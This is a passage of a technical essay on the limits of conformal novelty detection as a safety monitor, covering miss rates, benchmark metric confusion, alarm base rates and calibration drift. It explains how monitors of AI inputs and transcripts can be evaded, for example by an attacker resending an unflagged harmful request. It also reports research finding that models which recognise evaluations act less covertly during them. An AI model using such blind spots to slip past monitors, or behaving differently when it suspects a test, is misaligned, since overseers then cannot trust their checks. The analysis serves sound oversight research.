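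Anything that follows from the guarantee alone must be true of all of these monitors. None of them detects novelties better than chance, so the guarantee cannot imply that a monitor does. Developers choose a score because they have some reason to think it separates novelties from ordinary inputs, and any claim that the monitor detects novelties depends on that reason, not on the theorem.

### The limit set by overlapping distributions

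A better anomaly score can improve detection only up to a limit set by the total variation distance between the inlier distribution P and the alternative Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under P and Q. If A is the set of inputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, then the false alarm rate is P(A) and the detection rate is Q(A), so Q(A) cannot exceed P(A) by more than this distance.

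The set A depends on the calibration set. If the new input is independent of the calibration data, the inequality holds for each possible calibration set and so also for the average over them. The average of P(A) is at most α, which gives

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q).$$

If the distance is 5%, no detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch more than 6% of the novelties, regardless of its design or how much data the developer collects. A developer who claims at most 1% false alarms and at most 1% misses is claiming a detection rate of at least 99%, which requires a distance of at least 98% between the two distributions. The conformal theorem doesn't establish that distance, because the distance depends on Q and Q does not appear in the theorem.

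The same limit appears in another form in the work of Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, which introduces a novelty detector based on a neural network's gradients. For a test in which half the inputs are novelties, they write the detector's overall error rate as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + P(A) - Q(A)\big).$$

Q(A) − P(A) is at most the total variation distance, so a distance of 10% means an error rate of at least 45%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

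The limit applies to decisions about one input at a time. Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a worn sensor raises the mean to 0.1. The distance between the two score distributions is only about 4%, and a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 1.3% of the affected readings. But the average of 10,000 affected readings would be ten standard errors above the ordinary mean, so a test on the whole batch would almost certainly find the fault. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that most statistical tests of this kind are applied to a collection of samples. A monitor that has to decide whether to let each input through as it arrives can't wait to collect a batch.

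### One false alarm rate and many miss rates

The bell curve also shows how much the miss rate can vary under the same guarantee. Suppose the calibration set is very large, so that the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds 2.326, the value that 1% of ordinary scores exceed. Suppose also that novelty scores follow a bell curve with the same width but a different mean.

| Mean score of the alternative | Detection rate | Miss rate | Upper limit from total variation |
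|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 99.96% | 39% |
| 0 | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 39% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | 69% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 88% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 96% |

The false alarm rate is 1% in every row. A developer who has only ordinary data has no way to tell which row applies.

For the positive means, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no other rule based on this score detects more at the same false alarm rate. So when the mean is 1, the best possible detection rate is 9%. The total variation limit of 39% is looser because the gap between the detection and false alarm rates reaches its maximum only at a lower threshold of 0.5, where the monitor would also flag 31% of ordinary inputs.

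In the top row, the detector scores the novelties as more ordinary than the ordinary inputs, so the monitor catches fewer of them than a random alarm would. A monitor that flagged unusually low scores would catch 9%, but to build it, the developer would have to know that novelties score low.

A smaller α lowers the detection rate in every row. When the mean is 3, lowering α from 1% to 0.01% reduces the detection rate from 75% to 24%. Detection also depends on chance in the calibration set, because a set that produces a higher realised false alarm rate also produces a higher detection rate. When the mean is 2, a realised false alarm rate of 0.5% gives a detection rate of 28%, and one of 1.7% gives 45%.

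### Alternatives that a given detector always misses

The detector may not measure how the distributions differ, so a distance between them, however large, does not ensure detection, though the table may suggest otherwise.

A fixed anomaly score and calibration set determine which inputs raise no alarm, and on average these inputs make up at least 99% of ordinary traffic. The monitor misses 100% of any alternative distribution confined to them. For example, someone who finds one harmful request that raises no alarm can send it a million times, and the deterministic monitor will miss it every time. If that exact request never occurs in ordinary traffic, the total variation distance is 100%, the largest possible, and the upper limit above does not exclude any miss rate.

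Seleznova and colleagues state the general result as a "no free lunch" theorem. For any detector and any inlier distribution, there is an alternative on which the detector does no better than random guessing. To prove this, they choose an alternative Q that puts no more probability on the alarm set A than the inlier distribution P does, so that Q(A) ≤ P(A). Their error formula then gives an error rate of at least 50%.

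Lowering the threshold can catch inputs that scored just below it, but Zhang and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that for some alternatives the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. An anomaly score reduces an image or a message to one number, so many different inputs share the same score. An alternative can shift probability among inputs with equal scores, which changes which inputs occur but leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. This is possible for any score that discards some information about the input, as every practical score does.

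In their worked example, inliers are points in the plane that follow a two-dimensional bell curve around the origin. The detector uses the exact distribution to score each point by how improbable it is, which depends only on its distance from the origin. At α = 1%, it flags points more than about 3.03 units away. The first alternative flips the sign of an inlier's second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have different signs, which leaves two of the four quadrants empty. The second moves every inlier onto the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. Both changes would be obvious on a plot of a few hundred points, but the detector still flags only 1% of the points in each case because the distances have not changed.

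A detector that checks whether the two coordinates are equal would do better on the diagonal line. It would catch every point there with practically no false alarms, but it would miss almost everything else. On the half-empty plane, no detector with a 1% false alarm rate can catch more than 2% of the alternative, because the alternative is nowhere more than twice as dense as the inliers. The total variation distance there is 50%, which alone would allow a detection rate of up to 51%.

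Every detector misses some alternative, but no single alternative is missed by all of them, so the developer needs to know something about the alternatives to choose a detector. Magesh and colleagues say that nobody can give a theoretical guarantee on detection without prior information about the class of possible alternatives, and that this information is usually unavailable in practice. They add that this is why researchers compare detectors by experiment, at equal false alarm rates.

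Magesh and colleagues also show that adding anomaly scores together can create a blind spot. Suppose a monitor adds two scores that follow independent bell curves with mean 0 for ordinary inputs. If a kind of novelty raises the first score by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the sum does not change, and the monitor detects 1% of these novelties at α = 1%. They suggest testing each score separately and combining the p-values with a procedure modelled on Benjamini and Hochberg's, which raises the detection rate in this example to about 6%.

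But when a novelty raises both scores by 1, the separate tests detect about 11% and the sum detects 18%. When it lowers both by 1, each method detects less than 0.1%. Magesh and colleagues prove a strong limit on their method's false alarm rate, which holds with high probability for the developer's own calibration set. Their evidence on detection comes from experiments, in which the combined method performed more evenly across data sets than single scores did.

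### Are these alternatives contrived?

Ordinary points moved onto a diagonal line seem like a contrived example of novelty. A critic might add that they are not really novel, because each could also have been an ordinary input. Seleznova and colleagues respond to their own theorem in roughly this way. They redefine the task as finding the support of the inlier distribution, the set of inputs that ordinary traffic can produce, and count only inputs outside it as certain novelties. They reason that whether a model can handle an input depends on the model and the input, not on which unknown source the input came from.

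With this definition, Seleznova and colleagues can prove that certain alarms are correct. Suppose a neural network turns each input into a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points for inliers lie in one flat plane through the origin. If a new input's point lies off the plane, then under a mild continuity condition the input cannot be an inlier, so an alarm is correct. If the point lies in the plane, the theorem doesn't establish whether the input is ordinary or novel. Seleznova and colleagues therefore call such certificates one-sided. They also prove that if the inliers' points fill the whole space, the detector never flags anything. The one-sided guarantee is much stronger than a 1% cap on false alarms because it eliminates them entirely in the ideal case, but it still doesn't limit misses.

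The redefinition eliminates the diagonal line, but detectors also miss novelties that nobody designed to fool them. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* examines models that assign a probability density to each image, so low density is a natural anomaly score. It describes a model trained on pictures of clothing that rates handwritten digits as more likely than clothing. Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. For such pairs, likelihood-based detection is worse than random, as in the −1 row of the table above.

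Researchers disagree about the cause. One view is that house numbers lie in a region where the distribution of ordinary photographs is dense, but the region is so small that a sample practically never includes it. Zhang and colleagues think it more plausible that the models are wrong. They would not expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles even with infinitely many samples, though they concede that nobody can test this assumption.

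Their calculation shows how small the model's mistake can be. Suppose the inliers are a million equally common images and the novelties are 10,000 others. A perfect model gives each inlier a probability of one in a million and each novelty a probability of zero. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability from the inliers to the novelties. Each inlier now has a probability of 0.99 in a million, which is less than each novelty's one in a million. Yet the average log-probability of the inliers, a standard measure of such a model's quality, falls only from −13.82 to −13.83. If a conformal test used improbability under this model as its anomaly score, every novelty would get a p-value of 1, the highest possible.

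If the models are at fault, better models may help. Zhang and colleagues report that developers can train a model to give low probability to a particular set of novel images without losing much accuracy on ordinary ones, but this requires examples of the novelty. A more accurate model of ordinary data also doesn't always detect more novelties. In one of their experiments, the ordinary images came from a known image-generating model, and the novelties were photographs of celebrities. When they used that model's exact probabilities, a random ordinary image scored as more ordinary than a random celebrity photograph 96% of the time. When they used a poorly trained imitation of the model, this happened 98% of the time.

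Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible to learn from ordinary data, even if inliers and novelties never overlap. Any finite sample of ordinary inputs is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two. The charge that the alternatives are "not really novel" therefore also fails on theoretical grounds.

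The objection is right that these are worst-case results and do not predict a typical miss rate. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks, and suggest that real data may have favourable properties that the worst cases lack. But a detection rate measured on one set of novelties may not carry over to another. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested this in over 10,000 experiments on image classification. They tuned each detector to separate ordinary images from one set of outliers and then tested it on a different set. Accuracy was well below what the usual tests with a single outlier set suggest, and on larger, more realistic images it approached that of random guessing. The detectors date from 2019 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

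An attacker also makes the worst case more likely than it would be by chance. Somebody trying to get a harmful request past a monitor will keep trying until one gets through, whereas novel inputs that arise naturally are not chosen to evade the detector.

### When a "false positive" is a miss

Research vocabulary makes it easier to confuse false alarms with misses. Machine learning researchers usually call novelty detection out-of-distribution detection, and one of their most common benchmark figures is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. In many papers the "positive" inputs are the ordinary ones. *In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR95 as the fraction of novelties that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. This "false positive rate" is therefore the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

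Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, use this convention to compare five detectors, averaging results over six sets of novel images. FPR95 ranged from 33% to 51% when the ordinary data was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and from 57% to 80% when it was CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Read correctly, as miss rates, these figures are direct evidence against inferring few misses from few false alarms, because the false alarm rate was 5% in all ten cases. The paper highlights an improvement of 16.57 percentage points in FPR95 over a competing method on CIFAR-100. This is a reduction in misses, from 73.60% to 57.03%, with no change in false alarms.

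Other work uses the name FPR95 for the opposite quantity, a false alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold so that the detector flags at least 95% of anomalous inputs, then reports the share of ordinary inputs it also flags. Both conventions are still in use, since *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ordinary inputs as positive.

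| Term | Meaning if inliers are "positive" | Meaning if novelties are "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | One minus the false alarm rate | Detection rate |
| False positive rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| True negative rate | Detection rate | One minus the false alarm rate |
| FPR95 | Miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5% | False alarm rate when the miss rate is 5% |
| Example | Morteza and Li | *OOD-RL-Bench* |

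In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found that papers on outlier detection cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so. They propose writing FPR95 with the subscript ID when ordinary inputs are the positive class and with the subscript OOD when novelties are.

The mix-up can go unnoticed because the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate sometimes equals the false alarm rate at a 5% miss rate. Both are 8.8% if the scores of inliers and novelties follow normal distributions of equal width whose means are three standard deviations apart. But if the novelties' scores are three times as spread out as the inliers', with the same means, the detector misses 33% of novelties at a 5% false alarm rate. To miss only 5% of novelties, it would have to flag 97% of inliers. A reader who saw the 33% in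 one paper and the 97% in another would think the papers described different detectors.

Many papers also report AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random novelty a higher novelty score than a random inlier. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but it doesn't give the miss rate at the chosen threshold. For the equal bell curves three standard deviations apart, AUROC is 98%, but a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate misses a quarter of the novelties.

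Even a survey of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), confuses misses with false alarms. It defines FPR95 as the proportion of novelties that the detector mistakes for ordinary inputs, and in the same sentence describes it as a measure of the "propensity for false alarms". A reader used to benchmarks that report FPR95 could easily take a conformal paper's guarantee of a false positive rate of at most 1% to mean that at most 1% of novelties go undetected. The guarantee means that the monitor flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs.

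## Unusual inputs, dangerous inputs and the meaning of silence

Even a correctly reported miss rate measures only how often the test misses unusual inputs, and not all unusual inputs are dangerous. An operator who sees an alarm wants to know whether something bad is about to happen. That depends on whether the input is unusual, whether the model will err on it, and whether the error would do serious harm. A conformal novelty test checks only the first of these.

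### Novelty, error and harm

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues separate novelty from error by defining a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. The scope can include unusual inputs and exclude ordinary ones. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs and gave them to a neural network that classifies 93.7% of the originals correctly. Accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. If the network still labels a brightened photo of a cat as a cat, a monitor that flags the photo is right that it is novel but stops the system unnecessarily.

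The same is true of robots. *VLA-Scope (2026)* tested a robot controlled by a model that takes in images and instructions, with 200 runs for each of several kinds of change. The robot failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera but only 27.5% with a changed layout. If an alarm correctly detected a changed layout, the robot would therefore still succeed nearly three times out of four.

Models also fail on inputs that look familiar. The network in the brightness demonstration misclassifies 6.3% of the unaltered test photographs. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with a more serious case, object detectors that miss people. In some of these failures the detector's internal features appear normal, so a monitor that checks for abnormal features would not raise an alarm.

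The calibration data may also contain a hazard. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training data, which researchers usually treat as ordinary by definition, often contain inputs that the model gets wrong. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images.

This kind of hazard is especially awkward for a conformal monitor because the cap on false alarms also limits how often the monitor can flag it. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's ordinary requests ask for help with fraud, and the calibration set is a random sample of that traffic. The fraud requests are then inliers, so in the theorem's terms any alarm they trigger is a false alarm. Improving the anomaly score cannot raise the limit, because even if the fraud requests get the highest scores of all, a test with α = 1% flags at most 1% of the traffic on average, and so at most a fifth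 of the fraud requests.

A developer can remove known failures from the calibration set. The guarantee then covers new inputs that the model handles correctly, as it does for the robot monitors that calibrate on successful runs. Guérin and colleagues did something similar when they fitted a simple monitor using only the training images that the network classified correctly. On average, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, and someone has to recognise the failures first.

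Some errors do more harm than others. Labelling a frog as a ship in a photo album harms nobody, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill someone. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* therefore trains its monitor on examples of missed people instead of a general measure of error. Developers can't get labels for harmful errors from the model alone, because the harm depends on what the rest of the system does with the output.

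### Errors that a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues also asked how safe a system would be if its novelty detector never made a mistake. They paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine sets of unusual ones and used two network designs, which gave 54 test scenarios. The unusual images showed new classes, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to fool the network. Because they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a detector that rejected all of those and accepted all the ordinary ones.

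When the unusual images showed new classes, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or designed to fool the network, and it rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

The 7% depends on how common novel images are in the test. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes. It misclassifies 630 ordinary images and all the new ones, so the perfect detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. With the same ordinary images but only 100 from new classes, the detector misses 630 of 730 errors, or 86%. In a system that rarely receives novel inputs, most errors could occur on ordinary ones.

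Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed when they counted detected errors instead of detected novelties. They recommend judging monitors by how many errors each one detects, which researchers can do with existing labelled data sets and no new methods.

### Detectors that measure something else

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many real novelty detectors don't measure novelty at all. They mainly criticize detectors built on a classifier trained only on ordinary data. Some of these detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Others measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different source.

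To show how feature-based detection can fail, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. A standard detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

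A classifier can be uncertain about ordinary images and confident about novel ones. Many ordinary photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, contain several objects, and a classifier is unsure about these because more than one label is correct. Detectors could barely separate them from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures often received confident labels, and all the uncertainty methods performed close to chance on them. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of novel images. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector that used the classifier's confidence in its top label missed 66.5% of the novel images on average.

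Larger models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. To estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and novel images, though a real developer wouldn't have the novel images in advance. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, the AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the same features better.

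When a detector is built on a generative model, a more accurate model of ordinary data can detect fewer novelties, as the celebrity photographs showed. One reason is that the probability that an input came from another source depends on how probable the input is in that source, as well as in the ordinary data. Li and colleagues give an example in which ordinary values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel values follow one around 2. At a 1% false alarm rate, a detector with a perfect model of the ordinary values flags those beyond ±2.58 and catches about 28% of the novelties. At the same rate, a detector with a badly wrong model, centred far below 0, flags only values above 2.33 and catches 37%.

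Outlier exposure, a common remedy, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a sample of unusual images. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved the detection of most new classes but reduced the classifier's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

If a conformal test uses the classifier's uncertainty as its score, it gives the developer a valid limit on how often ordinary inputs make the classifier unusually unsure, but that is not the quantity the developer needs to limit.

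However, Li and colleagues want detectors that estimate the probability that an input came from a different source, while Guérin and colleagues want detectors that catch the model's errors. An alarm on an ordinary photograph of several objects is a mistake by Li and colleagues' standard, but a success by Guérin and colleagues' standard if the classifier mislabeled the photograph. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. At a 5% false alarm rate, detectors missed about 95% of sentence pairs taken from image captions, but those misses do no harm where the model still classifies the pairs correctly.

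### Novelty as a warning when failures have no labels

Judging a monitor by errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong. After deployment, the right answer may arrive late or never, and nobody has examples of a failure that hasn't happened yet. A novelty detector needs only examples of ordinary inputs. The position paper *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* defends novelty detection by arguing that a network can predict reliably only where its training data provide support. An input without that support therefore calls for caution, whatever the eventual error might be. In the paper's cost-benefit analysis of software that outlines polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more than 40%.

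In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared a novelty monitor with an error monitor on a network that locates runways in images taken during landing. The novelty monitor checked whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor compared the network's internal outputs with those from detections known to be correct.

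The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated landing images. The novelty monitor caught errors on 4.1% of all images and rejected another 15.0% that the network had handled correctly. About 21% of the images it flagged were therefore errors, close to the rate for the whole set, so novelty hardly predicted error. The error monitor caught nearly as many errors, on 4.0% of images, but wrongly rejected only 6.6% of all images.

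Then the researchers added noise, blur, fog and glare. With the heaviest noise, the network erred on 81.6% of images. The novelty monitor caught all of these errors, while the error monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of images. With the lightest noise, the novelty monitor again caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. With a moderate frosted blur, the network erred on nearly 39% of images, and the novelty monitor caught errors on only 6% of images.

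The novelty monitor served mainly to shut the system down when the image was badly degraded. Dario and colleagues consider that acceptable because such conditions are rare, and they suggest using both monitors in sequence. They conclude, however, that the combined monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

An alarm can be useful even when the model handles the flagged input correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detectors that prompt developers to retrain a model and revise its safety case, for example after the lighting fails in a warehouse where a robot works. This use requires evidence that conditions have changed, but not a prediction that the next action will fail.

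### What an alarm implies

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the input is an inlier, so a p-value of 1% doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the input is an inlier. To find the chance that a flagged input is dangerous, an operator needs Bayes' rule and two numbers that the conformal theorem doesn't provide: how common dangerous inputs are, and how often the monitor catches them.

Let π be the share of inputs that are dangerous, d the monitor's detection rate on them, and f the share of all other inputs that raise an alarm. Then

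$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f},$$

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi (1-d)}{\pi (1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If all the other inputs are inliers, the theorem keeps f at or below α on average. It does not limit alarms from harmless novelties, and these alarms can make f much larger.

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which ten are dangerous novelties and the rest are inliers. Its monitor flags every input with a p-value of 1% or less, with a false alarm rate of exactly 1% and a detection rate of 90%. It raises about 10,000 alarms, of which 9 are real, so a flagged input has about a 99.9% chance of being an inlier. If half of all inputs were dangerous novelties of the same kind, that chance would be only 1.1%. Reading the 1% false alarm rate as the chance that a flagged input is an inlier would then be nearly right, but few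 monitored systems receive that many dangerous inputs.

The alarm is still informative, because a flagged input is about 90 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But if each check takes five minutes, reviewers will spend more than 800 hours finding nine dangerous inputs.

### What silence implies

In the same example, only one input in 100,000 is dangerous to begin with. About 990,000 inputs raise no alarm, and one of them is dangerous. A developer could truthfully report that only about one in a million unflagged inputs is dangerous, and a reader would probably credit the monitor, although the figure is low partly because dangerous inputs were already rare. Changing the detection rate shows how much of the figure is due to the monitor.

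| Detection rate | Dangerous inputs caught, on average | Dangerous inputs missed, on average | Danger among silent inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1 in 198,000 |
| 1% (random alarm) | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 1 in 99,000 |

The conformal guarantee allows a monitor to catch no dangerous inputs. Even with such a monitor, 99,999 of every 100,000 unflagged inputs are harmless. An unflagged input is then very slightly more likely to be dangerous than an average one, because the monitor flags only harmless inputs.

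When false alarms and dangerous inputs are both rare, the fraction of unflagged inputs that are dangerous is roughly π(1 − d), where π is the fraction of all inputs that are dangerous and d is the detection rate. A record of harm among unflagged inputs can at best be used to estimate this product. A developer would see a rate of one in a million if ten inputs per million were dangerous and 90% of them were detected, but also if one input per million were dangerous and none were detected. A low rate of harm among unflagged inputs may therefore be due to the rarity of dangerous inputs rather than to detection.

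A clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. If one input in 100,000 is dangerous, a monitor with a 90% detection rate has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 100,000 inputs without a miss, while a monitor that detects nothing has a 37% chance. These figures also assume that somebody notices every miss, although a miss raises no alarm.

If a safety case only has to show that total harm stays within a fixed limit, the rarity of dangerous inputs may be enough, provided the developer has evidence for it and it lasts. But attackers or a new group of users could make dangerous inputs a hundred times as common. There would then be 1,000 in every million inputs. The monitor with 90% detection would miss about 100 of them, and the monitor that detects nothing would miss them all.

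## Exchangeability after deployment

A surge of attacks does not affect the cap on false alarms, which applies only to inliers, but a change in the ordinary inputs can. The cap holds only if the calibration inputs are exchangeable with the ordinary inputs that the system receives in use. After such a change, the ordinary inputs no longer come from the calibration distribution, so they are not inliers in the theorem's sense. The theorem is still true, but it no longer covers the inputs that the operator wants to let through.

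A developer installs a novelty monitor because inputs may change after deployment, but the guarantee holds only while they remain exchangeable with the calibration data. If somebody repaints a warehouse and the robots work as before, the theorem does not limit how many alarms the new walls will cause. The developer also cannot check the assumption beforehand, because it concerns inputs that have not arrived yet.

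### Drift in ordinary traffic

Suppose again that ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a very large calibration set puts the threshold at 2.326. Over the following year, a chatbot's users start pasting in longer documents, which the detector scores as slightly unusual, and the mean score of harmless messages rises to 0.5. The false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. With 100,000 ordinary messages a day, reviewers make about 3,400 needless checks instead of 1,000.

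The total variation bound on detection also applies here, with the drifted traffic in place of the alternative. The total variation distance between the two bell curves is about 20%, so the bound allows a false alarm rate of up to 21%. The real increase is much smaller because most of the change is in the middle of the curve, far below the threshold. But a developer who knew only the distance, and not the shape of the drift, would have to plan for 21,000 false alarms a day.

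Drift that lowers scores is worse for safety than drift that raises them. Suppose dirt on a camera lens blurs every image, and the detector, which reacts to fine detail, scores everything half a standard deviation lower. The false alarm rate drops to 0.24%, or about 240 a day. If the mean score for novelties also falls, from 3 to 2.5, the detection rate falls from 75% to 57%. An operator who watches only the number of alarms would think the monitor had improved.

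An alarm rate that stays at 1% isn't evidence of exchangeability either, because two changes can cancel out. Suppose that on a day when the lens is dirty, 1,350 of the 100,000 inputs are novelties with a mean score of 2.5. The monitor raises about 230 false alarms and 770 true ones, and misses about 580 novelties. The total of 1,000 alarms is what the operator expected from ordinary traffic alone. The rate can also stay constant without novelties. If scores rise by 0.5 for 24% of the traffic and fall by 0.5 for the rest, the overall rate is still 1%, although the rate in the smaller group is almost three and a half times what it was.

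An operator can learn more from the whole distribution of p-values than from the alarm count. On the day with the dirty lens, too few p-values would be small and too many would be large. This check fails when the inputs change but their scores do not, as when the points moved onto a diagonal line without changing their distance from the origin. An unexpected alarm rate doesn't prove drift. A monitor with 999 calibration inputs may have had a false alarm rate of 1.5% from its first day because of an unlucky calibration set.

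### Dependence, selection and feedback

Exchangeability can fail even if the world stays the same. Hennhöfer and colleagues give measurements over time and across space as examples, because in both cases an input's position carries information about its value.

Suppose a developer calibrates a video monitor on 990 frames, 99 from each of ten clips, and that frames from the same clip have nearly the same score. At α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm if at most eight calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Since each clip contributes 99 similar scores, the 990 frames amount to only ten observations for this purpose, and a frame from a new clip raises an alarm only if that clip outscores all ten old ones. This happens one time in eleven, so the false alarm rate is about 9% instead of 1%.

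Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, faced this problem in a monitor for a self-driving car. The monitor measures how much several neural networks' predictions of where a pedestrian will walk next differ, and hands control to a more cautious program when they differ too much. Positions along one pedestrian's path are correlated, so the researchers took one random point from each path for calibration, which meant that each calibration point came from a different person, and used the rest for training.

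That repair makes the calibration points exchangeable with a single point on a new path, which is enough for the 1% cap to hold at that point, but false alarms can still cluster. If a monitor calibrated this way runs on clips of 300 nearly identical frames, one clip in a hundred sets off 300 false alarms and the other 99 set off none. The false-alarm rate still averages 1%, but whoever answers the alarms gets them in large bursts with long gaps between.

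The calibration data may also come from unrepresentative people. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, consider a monitor that looks for malicious prompts to a language model. To be sure its reference prompts are harmless, a developer might collect them from a chosen group, whose prompts may not resemble those of users in general. In the earlier example, where the detector scored every Welsh message above every English one, English-speaking volunteers would supply a calibration set with no Welsh. The monitor would then flag every ordinary Welsh message as well as 1% of the English ones, and the overall false alarm rate would double to about 2%.

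Selection can also make a monitor flag too little. If the developer's own security staff supply the calibration prompts, and their harmless prompts are odder than most people's, the threshold will be too high for ordinary users and the monitor will miss more novelties. Lee and colleagues tested their method on real malicious prompts, but they drew the reference prompts and the harmless test prompts at random from the same pool, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of selection.

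Feedback is the fourth way the assumption can fail. A car that slows down after each alarm spends more time at low speed, where its camera's view may differ from the calibration drives and set off further alarms. When a chatbot blocks flagged messages, harmless users learn to reword them, which lowers the scores of ordinary traffic.

The monitor's own decisions can also distort a later calibration set. Suppose a developer recalibrates every month on the traffic that raised no alarm, assuming that this traffic is fine. This leaves out the ordinary inputs that were flagged by mistake, which are the highest-scoring ones. Each new threshold is therefore lower, because it also flags the top 1% of the ordinary inputs that the previous threshold let through. After ten recalibrations, the monitor flags about 10.5% of ordinary inputs, although the inputs never changed. To avoid this, reviewers have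 to put the false alarms back into the calibration set.

### Test logs and models that recognise a test

Some monitors score the behaviour of an AI system, such as the transcript of an agent's actions, rather than the requests it receives. Before release, the only transcripts available for calibration may come from tests. These can stand in for deployment transcripts only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in deployment.

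Apollo Research and OpenAI gave a reason to doubt exchangeability after deployment in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The models they studied often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and this awareness made covert actions less frequent. A model that can recognise a test can behave differently during it, whether or not anyone intended this.

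A model's accuracy at telling tests from real use also gives a minimum for the mismatch between them. If a model sees equal numbers of test inputs and real inputs and labels 80% of them correctly, the total variation distance between the two is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 60%. For a monitor calibrated to a 1% false alarm rate on tests, the upper bound on the rate in use is then at least 61%. The actual rate may still be close to 1%, because the features that reveal a test need not affect the anomaly score.

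The direction of the error depends on the tests. If the model is unusually careful when it recognises a test, the harmless shortcuts it takes in normal use will look strange by comparison and cause false alarms. If the tests consist of contrived temptations that produce odd transcripts, the calibration scores will be too high and the monitor will flag too little in use. A developer could instead calibrate on transcripts from real use, but nobody has checked all of those, and if some contain covert actions, the monitor will treat similar actions as normal.

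### Reweighting the calibration set

One repair keeps the old calibration data and changes how much each input counts. Let P be the distribution of the calibration inputs and Q that of ordinary inputs in use. If an input x is twice as common under Q as under P, it gets a weight w(x) of 2. For an input x with score S, the weighted p-value is

$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{S_i \ge S\}}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)},$$

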